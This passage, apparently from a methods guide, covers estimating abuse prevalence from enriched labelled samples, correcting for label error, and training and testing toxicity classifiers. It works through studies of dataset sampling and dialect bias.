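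This is correct if the 60,000 were all the flagged tweets that remained, or a random selection of them. The paper's formula defines them as all the remaining flagged tweets, but there were probably more than 60,000. Judging by its precision (40%) and recall (27%) against expert labels, the classifier would flag about 4.8% of tweets, or 95,000 of the nearly 2 million outside the representative sample. This figure is rough because the precision and recall may have been measured at a different cut-off from the one used for flagging. If the team took only some of the flagged tweets, the paper doesn't explain how the team chose them.

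If the team chose the extra 60,000 tweets by taking the highest-scoring flagged ones, the weights would be wrong. Suppose that 40% of all flagged tweets are abusive or problematic, but 60% of the extra ones are. The rate among labelled tweets with a flag would then be 57%, and the estimate for all tweets would be 8.0% instead of 7.1%. The error is modest because flagged tweets are a small part of the total. The simplest check is to estimate the rate from the representative 215,000 tweets alone. At a prevalence of 7%, they should contain about 15,000 positives, so the extra tweets were hardly needed to estimate the overall rate.

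The printed formula also has a mistake. The weights should use the share of a day's tweets that the classifier flagged, but the formula divides by the number of flagged tweets in the whole year instead of the number of tweets that day. With the printed formula, flagged and unflagged tweets would each count for about half of the total, and the estimate would be around 23%. The published estimate is 7.1%, so the team's code probably doesn't have this mistake.

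An estimate from the experts' labels would need an extra correction. Three experts labelled a smaller set of tweets (568 according to the paper's text, 1,000 according to one of its figures and Amnesty International). The team selected half of this set from tweets that both the classifier and a sentiment analysis program had marked as negative, but the published weights account only for the classifier. This matters because Amnesty International based its results on a subset of the volunteers' and experts' labels, and says elsewhere that the experts identified one tweet in 14 (7.1%) as abusive or problematic.

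#### Disagreement and deleted tweets

The volunteers agreed with each other much less than the experts did, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the experts. Measured against the experts' labels, the volunteers' combined labels had a precision of 41% and a recall of 53%, so the volunteers marked about 0.53 / 0.41 = 1.3 times as many tweets as the experts did. Many of their errors cancelled out in the total, but the experts considered more than half of the tweets marked by the volunteers to be harmless.

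Deleted tweets are probably a larger source of error than the weights. A full year at 10,000 tweets per day would be 3.65 million, so about 40% were missing, presumably mostly because of deletions and suspended accounts. Amnesty International acknowledges that the true scale of abuse was probably higher. If 40% of all tweets had disappeared and the missing tweets were twice as likely to be abusive or problematic as the rest, the true rate would be 9.9%. Weighting cannot correct for this because the missing tweets could not be sampled.

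Even the number of labelled tweets is uncertain. The findings give 288,000, while Amnesty International UK's *Women abused on Twitter every 30 seconds* (2018) gives 228,000. The smaller number seems more likely because the team had prepared only 275,000 tweets.

The study's table also shows that black women were 63% more likely than white women to be mentioned in abusive or problematic tweets (11.1% against 6.8%). The study's headline finding puts this figure at 84%, but that is the difference for abusive tweets alone (2.2% against 1.2%).

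### When the labels are wrong

Even perfect weights can't correct wrong labels. If the true prevalence is θ, the annotators' sensitivity is *r* and their false positive rate is *f*, the measured prevalence is

*q* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

If the sensitivity is 90%, the false positive rate is 1% and the true prevalence is 0.2%, the measured prevalence is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998 = 1.18%. This estimate is nearly six times too high, and 85% of the measured positives are false. Missed positives lower the estimate by only 0.02 percentage points, while false positives raise it by about 1 percentage point.

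The Rogan–Gladen correction solves this equation for the true prevalence:

θ = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here the formula gives (0.0118 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to labels from language models and estimates the two error rates from a separate set of posts with known labels.

A small error in *f* makes the corrected prevalence badly wrong. If the false positive rate is really 1%, assuming 0.9% gives a corrected prevalence of 0.31%, and assuming 1.1% gives 0.09%. Estimating *f* from 2,000 checked negatives would leave a standard error of 0.25 percentage points in the corrected figure, more than the prevalence itself. Reducing that to 0.028 points, the sampling error of the equal split, would take about 160,000 checked negatives, eight times the whole labelling budget. Reviewing the positive labels in the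 bottom two strata, as suggested earlier, would take far less work.

The error rates used for the correction must also be those for the corpus. In the previous section, an annotator whose false positive rate varied by stratum had an overall rate of 3.8% on the enriched sample and 0.7% on the corpus. With 90% sensitivity, that annotator's weighted estimate would be about 0.86%. Correcting it with the corpus rate gives 0.2%, but using the enriched sample's rate gives minus 3.4%.

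Researchers usually replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar, does this whenever the measured rate is below the false positive rate of 3.2%. It also recalculates the corrected rate 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates, so that the intervals include the uncertainty in those error rates. This is good practice, but the 3.2% was estimated from only 94 pairs, which would be far too few to correct an estimate when the prevalence is 0.2%.

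The correction is also useless if the labelling model never gives a positive label. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a test in which a language model judge reported no defects. Since the measured rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, however many defects the model missed. Finding the true rate then requires independent human labels.

### Pinterest's practice

Pinterest has to keep checking for label error because a language model labels its daily samples. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Before the company publishes a new measure, it compares the model's labels with the majority votes of three human reviewers. After publication, people also label a random part of each day's sample. This part comes from the same probability design, so the model's error rates can be weighted to match what users see.

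Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the difference between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the measure is meant to detect. If sensitivity is 90%, the errors nearly cancel at the threshold of a tenth, because there are about as many false positives as missed positives. Higher false positive rates make the measured prevalence too high. For example, with a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the measured figure is 90% too high.

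False positives have a large effect on rare categories, so labelling mistakes mostly push the measured prevalence up. Pinterest therefore checks a sudden rise by relabelling the same items and sending experts the positives that contribute most to the estimate. If the model's errors caused the rise, the team measures the error rates again and corrects the estimates for the affected days. Dobi and colleagues report that most false positives are borderline content, so an inflated figure may still reflect content that users disliked.

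Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items per day, depending on the policy, and can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence by comparing weekly averages. In the running example, a new sample of 20,000 every day would give a daily margin of error of 27% of the prevalence, and by Pinterest's planning formula the project could detect only weekly changes of about 21% or more. If daily errors were correlated, for example because the labelling model had drifted, a change would have to be larger still to be detected.

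### Prediction-powered inference

The weighted estimate uses the scores to choose posts and then ignores them. Prediction-powered inference also uses a model's predictions to make the estimate more precise. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain the basic idea, which is to average the predictions over a large set of unlabelled posts and then correct the result with the average error on the labelled ones. If *g*ᵢ is the prediction for post *i*, the version for an enriched sample is

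p̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *g*ᵢ + (1/*N*) Σ *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all *N* posts and the second over the labelled ones. If the model overestimates harm everywhere, the first term is too high and the second is too low by the same amount, on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the predictions are. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

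The original method has no weights because it assumes that the labelled posts are a random sample. Using it unchanged on an enriched sample would be a serious mistake. If a model predicted zero for every post, the unweighted correction would give a prevalence of 11.7%, while the weighted one would give 0.2%.

Even accurate predictions improve the estimate only if they distinguish between posts in the same stratum, which matters most in the bottom 90%. If the researcher gives every post in a stratum the same predicted chance of being harmful, such as 0.6% for the next 9%, the predictions cancel out and the estimate is the same as before.

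A large language model can supply the predictions by labelling a random million posts from the bottom stratum, along with the 5,000 that people have labelled. At the GPT-6 Luna price given earlier, this would cost about $21 if the model's answers are short. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) gives a version of the formula that multiplies the predictions by a number λ (lambda). This version ignores the predictions at λ = 0 and uses them in full at λ = 1. The next table gives the standard error of the estimated number of positives in the bottom stratum, assuming the model finds 90% of them.

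| Model's false positive rate | Without predictions | λ = 1 | Best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 12,700 | 63,600 | 12,500 |
| 0.1% | 12,700 | 20,600 | 11,100 |
| 0.01% | 12,700 | 7,600 | 7,000 |

With a false positive rate of 1%, using the predictions in full makes the error five times as large, because the correction has to remove thousands of false positives using only 5,000 human labels. The best λ avoids this increase but barely reduces the error. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the method would reduce the standard error of the whole estimate from 0.028 to about 0.017 percentage points, a larger reduction than Neyman allocation gives, while keeping all 2,332 positives for training. Posts in the bottom stratum are mostly easy to judge, so a very low false positive rate may be achievable, but the project would have to measure it.

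Calculating the best λ from the labelled sample, as is usual, would be unreliable here because the stratum that matters has only two positives. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, so it is safer to choose one from a pilot or an earlier month, and to choose a low value. The method still requires caution when annotators find no positives in the bottom stratum.

Prediction-powered inference has other requirements:

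- The model must not have learned from the labels used for the correction. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show, with data on house prices, that it makes intervals too narrow. A project with no other labels can split them into several parts and predict each part with a model trained on the rest.
- The human labels must be correct, because the method corrects the model's errors and not the annotators'.
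- Every post must have a known chance of being labelled. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to labels collected in several waves, with each wave depending on the results of earlier ones. It still relies on weights, so it doesn't rescue rounds of active learning that simply took the highest-scoring posts.

One month's results can be applied to the next month's posts without new labels, under assumptions that *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) sets out. The simplest is that posts with a given score are as likely to be harmful as before. Suppose that next month, with the same frozen model and cut-offs, 60,000 posts reach the top stratum and 500,000 the one below it, while the next 9% stays at 4.5 million and the rest of the 50 million fall in the bottom stratum. The old rates would give 22,800 + 40,000 + 27,000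 + 18,000, or about 108,000 positives. But if people start using a new slur that the model doesn't detect, harmful posts will move into the bottom stratum and the estimate won't change. Labelling a few thousand new posts each month, sampled with known probabilities, would give the project a chance of noticing this.

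## Training a classifier on the enriched sample

The enriched sample in the running example has 2,332 positives and 17,668 negatives, so 11.7% of the new classifier's training posts are harmful, compared with 0.2% of posts in the corpus. Scaling the classifier's outputs down to allow for this difference would be a mistake here, because the project selected the posts by their text alone.

### Selection by text and selection by label

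Enrichment changes how often a particular wording appears in the training data, but the share of posts with that wording that are harmful stays about the same. For example, 300 of 1,000 identically worded posts might be harmful because of something outside the text, such as the post they answer. The scoring model gives all 1,000 the same score, so they all have the same chance of selection. If 100 of them enter the sample, about 30 will be harmful, and if 500 do, about 150 will be.

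Bayes' rule gives the general result:

P(harmful | text, selected) = P(harmful | text) × P(selected | text, harmful) / P(selected | text)

When selection depends only on the text, the last two probabilities are equal and cancel. If a classifier has learned the sample well and gives a post a probability of 0.5, that probability is right for the corpus too. The odds of a positive are 66 times as high in the sample as in the corpus (0.132 against 0.002), but dividing the classifier's odds by 66 to correct for this would wrongly turn its 50% into 1.5%.

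This works only if the classifier's input includes everything that affected selection. If the scoring model used whole posts and the classifier uses only the first 500 characters, two posts with the same first 500 characters may have had very different chances of selection.

Selecting by label has a different effect. Many teams delete negatives at random until the two classes are equal. In the running example, they would keep 2,332 of the 17,668 negatives, or 13.2%. Of 100 labelled posts with the wording above, all 30 harmful ones would stay but only about nine of the 70 harmless ones, so the classifier would learn that the wording is harmful about three quarters of the time.

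Balancing by label inflates the odds for every text by the same factor, 17,668 / 2,332 = 7.6, so it is easy to undo. If *q* is the classifier's output and *k* is the share of negatives that the team kept, the corrected probability is

*p* = *kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*)

| Output after balancing | Corrected probability (*k* = 0.132) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.7% |
| 0.8 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 54% |
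| 0.99 | 93% |

A post therefore needs an output of at least 0.88 before it is more likely to be harmful than not. The correction should undo only the deletion. Adjusting all the way to the corpus's 0.2% would turn an output of 0.5 into 0.2% instead of 11.7%. (The earlier calculations for half-positive training sets assumed that somebody had balanced them by label.)

If the team deletes negatives only from the low-scoring strata, *k* varies by stratum, so the team needs the original score of every new post to correct the classifier's output.

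### Whether to balance the classes

Balancing the classes is popular but seems to help only slightly. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on eight datasets in which the rarest class made up 4–13% of the posts. Without balancing, the average macro-F1 was 74.0%. Duplicating posts from the rarer classes raised it to 74.6%, deleting posts from the larger ones to 74.2%, and giving the rarer classes more weight in training to 74.1%. These gains are small compared with the variation between training runs, which exceeded a percentage point on some datasets.

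Focal loss, which reached 74.5%, multiplies the penalty for each post by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, the penalty falls to a ten-thousandth of its normal size for a post that the model gets right with 99% confidence, and to a quarter for one at 50%. This should suit an enriched sample with thousands of easy negatives. However, focal loss also gives extra influence to mislabelled posts, because they look like hard examples.

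Duplicating or reweighting positives inflates the classifier's outputs just as deleting negatives does. If each positive counts 7.6 times, the correction above applies with the same *k*. Focal loss has no fixed factor to correct for, so the researcher has to recalibrate the outputs on labelled posts kept out of training.

The study also tried dividing each class's probability by that class's share of the training data and choosing the class with the highest result. On the uncut enriched sample, this would turn a correct 11.7% into 50%, the reverse of the correction above. This makes the classifier flag more posts, but the result is no longer the probability that a post is harmful. The average macro-F1 was 73.8%, slightly worse than with no adjustment.

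With 11.7% positives, it is probably best to start by keeping all the negatives. The high-scoring negatives are some of the most useful posts in the sample, and deleting negatives at random would discard most of them.

### Bans and user reports

Selection can also depend on information that is not in the classifier's input. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, give the example of a large set of Wikipedia comments. Its creators enriched a random sample with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Projects that sample posts reported by users also select on such information.

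Suppose 10,000 posts in a corpus contain "see you after school" and 100 of them are threats. Users report 50 of the threats and 50 of the harmless posts, and the project labels only reported posts. Half of the labelled posts with this phrase are threats, compared with 1% of all posts with the phrase in the corpus.

No single factor can correct the harmful share among reported posts, because the effect of reporting varies with the text. An explicit death threat, for example, is harmful whether or not anybody reports it, so the harmful share for that text is nearly the same in reported and unreported posts. The solution is to also label a random sample of unreported posts and weight both groups using their inclusion probabilities.

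The problem goes away if annotators judge the text alone, because they would then give reported and unreported posts with the same wording the same label. But annotators should see the conversation, and those who do will often label such posts differently.

### What goes wrong with limited data

Almost every post is worded differently, so the classifier has to generalise from the labelled positives. Of these 2,332 positives, 81% come from the top 0.1% of posts by score, which contain only 19% of the corpus's positives. The bottom 99% of posts contain 45% of the corpus's positives but only 32 of the labelled ones. A classifier that missed every positive in the bottom 99% could still find 98.6% of the positives in the sample, but at most 55% of those in the corpus.

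Training on the enriched sample barely penalises a classifier for missing harm that the scoring model missed, so the classifier will tend to detect only the harm that the scoring model detected. Leaving whole groups out of the starting set had a similar effect in the active learning experiments.

Enrichment can also make an uninformative word look like a sign of harm, even when every label is correct. Suppose a word appears in 500,000 corpus posts, of which 1,000 (0.2%) are harmful. This matches the corpus average, so the word by itself does not help predict harm. Suppose also that the scoring model is unusually good at detecting harm in posts with this word, and puts 900 of the 1,000 harmful posts in the top 0.1% and the other 100 in the next 0.9%. The sample will then contain about 91 harmful posts with the word and, if the harmless ones have typical scores, about 177 harmless ones. This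 makes 34% of the labelled posts with the word harmful, nearly three times the sample's average.

This is consistent with the result for selection by text, because the chance of harm given the whole text is the same as before, even though the chance given that one word has changed. A classifier trained on few examples depends heavily on single words, so it may flag harmless posts that contain this one.

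### Training with sampling weights

The standard correction for this mismatch is to multiply each post's penalty by its sampling weight. The total then estimates the penalty over the whole corpus, so poor performance on the bottom 99% of posts raises that total substantially.

Full weighting increases variance enough to lose most of what enrichment gained. By the earlier calculation of effective sample size, the fully weighted positives are equivalent to only about 53 equally weighted ones, compared with the 40 in a random sample.

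Weighting also magnifies labelling mistakes. A positive in the bottom 90% counts as much as 900 positives from the top 0.1%. A false positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 25 false positives in the bottom 90%, with a total weight of 225,000, more than twice that of all the true positives.

A compromise is to cap the weights or take their square roots:

| Weights for the four strata, from bottom to top | Positive weight from the top 0.1% | From the next 0.9% | From the bottom 99% | Effective number of positives |
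| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (all equal) | 81% | 17% | 1% | 2,332 |
| Square roots (95, 30, 9.5, 3.2) | 55% | 35% | 10% | 1,190 |
| Capped at 90 (90, 90, 90, 10) | 33% | 62% | 5% | 910 |
| Capped at 900 (900, 900, 90, 10) | 23% | 43% | 34% | 240 |
| Full (9,000, 900, 90, 10) | 19% | 36% | 45% | 53 |

A cap of 90 makes the next 0.9% the main source of positives and still leaves the equivalent of 910. Because all these weights depend only on the score, and therefore only on the text, none of them requires a correction to the outputs.

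The table can't show which version of the weights produces the best classifier, but it takes little work to train one classifier with equal weights, one with square-root weights and one with weights capped at 90, then compare them on a validation sample. Weights may make little difference to a large neural network that fits every training post almost perfectly, because it has hardly any errors left to trade off.

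### Topics and authors

Wiegand and colleagues found extreme examples of misleading words in the tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected with 17 search terms. Many of these tweets discuss whether women should be football commentators, and the words most strongly associated with abuse were "commentator", "comedian" and "football". In the dataset by Founta and colleagues, which is closer to a random sample, most of the top words were swear words.

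To see what a classifier would learn from this, Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText, a simple text classifier, on the Waseem and Hovy data and ran it on 500 random new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the team read them, they found that at most 5% were.

In a second experiment, they removed 25 topic words that had no real connection to abuse and retrained the classifier. Macro-F1 on the same dataset fell from 80.5% to 74.7%. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3%. So part of the original performance came from recognising topics that happened to correlate with abuse in this dataset.

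Having few authors causes the same problem. One account wrote nearly all the racist tweets and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier can do well on this data by learning how those three people write.

These shortcuts stop working on other data, as the next table shows. Each figure is a macro-F1.

| Training data | Sampling | Tested on the same dataset | On Wikipedia comments | On Founta tweets | On Waseem and Hovy tweets |
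| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments | Random, with added abuse | 88.2% | – | 85.8% | 60.3% |
| Founta tweets | Random, with added abuse | 87.3% | 84.7% | – | 64.8% |
| Waseem and Hovy tweets | By topic | 80.5% | 61.2% | 60.9% | – |

The datasets also differ in their sources and definitions of abuse, so sampling may not explain the whole drop. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) avoided this problem by drawing all their posts from the same source. They sampled sets of 20,000 posts, either at random or by topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism", and trained a classifier on each.

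For Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 66% with random sampling and 52% with topic-based sampling. For comments on news sites, it was 34% and 29%. Topic-based sampling did worse on both sources, but the difference between the sources was larger, and Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more than the sampling method.

Their experiment can't show how much harm topic sampling does, though, because they tested each classifier on posts selected in the same way as its training posts. This measures how difficult each sample is. A classifier that flags most football tweets would pass such a test if the test tweets had the same bias.

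The cap on posts per author described earlier, which Wiegand and colleagues also suggest, makes it harder for a classifier to learn one person's style. The cap must apply to both harmless and harmful posts, because removing only a prolific author's surplus harmful posts would again select posts by label. To make topics harder to learn too, a team can group similar posts by their embeddings and cap each group, or randomly sample more posts that contain a suspicious word.

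### Identity terms

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, tested adding posts that contain the names of social groups. They trained a neural network on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Early classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

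The team looked for similar imbalances among 51 identity terms and added 4,620 texts containing the most affected ones. It took the texts from Wikipedia articles, which it assumed were non-toxic. When it checked 1,000, 99.5% were non-toxic. For each term, it added enough texts to bring the toxic share of comments containing that term down to the dataset's average. It did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be short.

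They then tested the network on 77,000 sentences made from templates, half of them toxic. Their main measure is the sum of the differences between the false positive rate for each identity term and the overall rate. It fell 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding 4,620 random texts instead raised it slightly, to 77.7. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed in either case.

The random texts probably failed because so few contained relevant words. If "gay" is as common in articles as it was in the comments, it would appear only about 23 times in 4,620 random texts.

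Selection and ordinary usage could both have caused the original imbalance. The added comments by blocked users presumably contained many insults, but people in Wikipedia discussions generally may also have used the word more often as an insult than as a description. A random sample would still contain any imbalance that came from ordinary usage.

To apply the method to the running example, suppose an identity term appears in 3% of the positives and 0.4% of the negatives. The sample then has about 70 harmful and 71 harmless posts with the term. Lowering the harmful share of these posts from half to 11.7% would take about 460 more harmless posts, and labelling them would use 2.3% of the budget. A project can draw them at random from corpus posts containing the term. This selects posts by their text, so it needs no correction. Annotators should still read them, because posts are less reliably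 harmless than encyclopaedia articles.

### African American English

Bias against a dialect is harder to fix because the labels may be wrong. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two datasets, one of 25,000 tweets selected with a hate speech lexicon and the larger release of the Founta data. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the chance that it was in African American English. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

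Classifiers trained on the two datasets repeated the pattern:

| Training data | False label | African American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexicon dataset | "Offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta data | "Abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These false positive rates take the annotators' labels as correct, so they may understate the problem.

To test whether annotators were partly responsible, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another was also told its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Among tweets in African American English, the share that workers thought could offend somebody fell from 42.5% in the first group to 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

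Since the tweets were identical, selection can't explain that difference. The lower ratings aren't necessarily right, because workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and 75% of them were white. But a project can easily tell its annotators which dialect a post is in, or give the post to people who speak that dialect.

The choice of annotators also affects the labels. In a later study by Sap's group, annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic (cited in the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026).

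In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and applied it to tweets by people who wrote mostly in either African American or white-aligned English. The gap between the two groups was largest for the dataset of tweets selected with a lexicon. The classifier trained on it labelled 17.3% of the African American English group's tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned group's.

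Davidson and colleagues suggest that the lexicon contributed. Some of its words are common in African American English, so the search collected an unusually large number of tweets in that dialect, and annotators marked many of them as offensive.

They repeated the comparison on only tweets containing a particular word. The ratio for "offensive" fell to 1.2 among tweets with a reclaimed racial slur and to 1.0 among tweets with a common misogynist insult. A few words therefore seem to account for much of the gap in that dataset. But the classifier trained on the Founta data labelled tweets with the misogynist insult as hateful 2.7 times as often when they were in African American English, so those words can't explain all of the disparity.

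Davidson and colleagues had no correct labels for the tweets they tested, so some of the difference in flagging rates could reflect real differences in content. Sap and colleagues likewise assumed that neither dialect is more toxic on average.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of such bias: the people who use the platform, the annotators, and the way a project selects posts. A small experiment can help separate the last two. Speakers of the dialect first relabel 200 posts from the training sample. If many labels change, the original labels contributed to the bias. The team then adds several hundred random posts in the dialect, with carefully checked labels, and retrains. If false positives fall further, selection also contributed.

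Concentrating on a few topics may be enough to address racial bias. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, divided the Founta tweets into topics and found that most had no association with African American English, but a few were both common in the dialect and often labelled abusive.

### Do newer models have the same biases?

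Small classifiers trained on the old datasets still score African American English as more toxic than standard American English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, one of the Detoxify models, and found that its toxicity scores were 1.8 times as high for African American English. For "identity hate" the ratio was 8.8, although the difference can be small when both scores are low.

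A large language model's biases can enter the enriched sample through its scores or labels, even if nobody fine-tunes the model on that sample. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), by Wang, Yu and colleagues, examined harmless comments that models wrongly called toxic and found that about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive term. Adding a few words about a topic before a comment also changed how often models flagged it, so a list of suspicious words won't catch every shortcut the models use.

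*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models on short hateful sentences, varying only the group attacked. The classification changed for 10.5% of the sentence templates with Hy4, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. All four models had a balanced accuracy of at least 95% on the full test, so overall accuracy was a poor indicator of these differences.

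Before choosing a model to score or label the corpus, researchers could find this kind of problem for a few cents by swapping the group names in a hundred hateful posts.

Even models built for moderation still have difficulty with reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, with labels from at least five members of the community concerned. Kappa between the systems and the community labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for a slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

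The models in that test were mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may do better. Adding a definition of reclaimed language to the instructions improved the results for some systems and worsened them for others. The F1 of Google's ShieldGemma rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because it gave lower scores to both reclaimed and derogatory uses, which could make it miss more real abuse.

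### Finding shortcuts before users do

The simplest check is to read the hundred words most strongly associated with the positive label. If "commentator" ranks above every insult, the sample is biased towards particular topics.

*UNMASK* (2026) automates a broader version of this. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task, each with short code that detects it. A second model then edits texts so that the method can check whether a pattern changes the classifier's answer. The method can find patterns, such as length or punctuation, that a word list would miss.

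Markov and colleagues took training texts that OpenAI's moderation model scored as harmful and deleted words as long as the score stayed above 0.8. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of what remained was unsafe wording, but the other 3% included full stops and fragments of misspelt words.

They also found that the phrase "all immigrants" alone could trigger a hate prediction. It appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of which were hateful. Another false signal was the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets. The same problem can arise in any project that takes extra positives from one source and most of its negatives from another. In the running example, the team should format known positives from user reports like the other posts and add some harmless posts from user reports.

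### Contrastive synthetic examples

When the corpus has too few examples to stop the classifier from relying on a shortcut, a team can write more. OpenAI's team used templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a real group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. The classifier can't tell these sentences apart by looking only for the insult or only for the word "black".

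The next table shows the area under the precision-recall curve on real OpenAI traffic. The first model learned from about 90,000 public examples, the second also had 69,000 curated synthetic ones, and the third had another 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic.

| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With real traffic as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
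| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The synthetic examples improved performance on hate from 0.417 to 0.551. The team credits the contrast between the paired sentences, which is plausible, but they did not run a comparison with 69,000 synthetic examples that lacked the contrast, a control similar to Dixon's random texts. Performance on extremely graphic violence fell by almost half.

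Labels from real traffic helped much more than synthetic examples in every category except harassment and violence, where the gains were closer. The synthetic examples also left some bias, and Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score. Contrastive examples are therefore best used to correct a known shortcut, after the project has labelled what it can from its own corpus.

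Replies that condemn hate are good candidates for such a repair because they often repeat the words they object to. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, identifies counterspeech as a weakness of fine-tuned models and recommends adding curated examples of it. A reply that quotes a hateful sentence can naturally be paired with that sentence.

Generating text in bulk is riskier. Markov and colleagues also had a language model write twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained. They labelled each example by what the prompt had asked for, such as hateful text, without anyone reading the result. Adding these examples made the moderation model worse.

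Earlier studies found that generated data helps, but many of them started with only a handful of labels. OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled set, and its team suspects that the mistakes in the generated data outweighed anything new in it. The running example falls between these cases, with plenty of open insults from the top 0.1% but only 32 positives from the bottom 99%. Generated examples might help with positives like those 32, provided that annotators read the examples first and the team running the project checks the effect on real posts.

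## Testing the classifier without overstating its performance

Testing on a held-out part of the enriched sample overstates the new classifier's performance, because most of the positives in that sample are easy for both the scoring model and the classifier to detect.

Suppose the project in the running example tests its classifier by cross-validation. It randomly divides each stratum's 5,000 labelled posts into five parts, trains five classifiers on four parts each, and tests each classifier on the remaining part. Copies of a text and posts by the same author should stay in the same part, or the classifier may score well by memorizing them. This lets the project use all 20,000 labels for testing. Suppose also that the classifier finds 95% of the positives in the top stratum but only 5% in the bottom one.

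| Stratum | Share of positives found | Labelled positives found | Corpus positives found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 0.1% | 95% | 1,805 of 1,900 | 18,050 of 19,000 |
| Next 0.9% | 80% | 320 of 400 | 28,800 of 36,000 |
| Next 9% | 40% | 12 of 30 | 10,800 of 27,000 |
| Bottom 90% | 5% | 0.1 of 2 | 900 of 18,000 |
| Total | | 2,137 of 2,332 (91.6%) | 58,550 of 100,000 (58.6%) |

The raw labels give a recall of 91.6%, but the classifier would find only 58.6% of the positives in the corpus. The sampling weights recover the second figure from the labelled posts. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if post *i* is positive, *f*ᵢ be 1 if the classifier flags it, and *w*ᵢ be its sampling weight. Then

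weighted recall = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

weighted precision = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

### False positives by stratum

Raw precision is misleading too. A simpler classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in every stratum would flag 1,866 positives and 883 negatives in the enriched sample, where 11.7% of posts are positive, giving a precision of 68%. In the corpus, it would flag 80,000 positives and about 2.5 million negatives, giving a precision of 3%.

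That second figure is probably too pessimistic. High-scoring negatives look more like hate than low-scoring ones do, so real false positive rates differ between strata. The next table uses more realistic rates for the first classifier.

| Stratum | False positive rate | Labelled negatives flagged | Corpus negatives flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 0.1% | 30% | 930 of 3,100 | 9,300 |
| Next 0.9% | 8% | 368 of 4,600 | 33,100 |
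| Next 9% | 1% | 50 of 4,970 | 44,700 |
| Bottom 90% | 0.02% | 1 of 4,998 | 9,000 |
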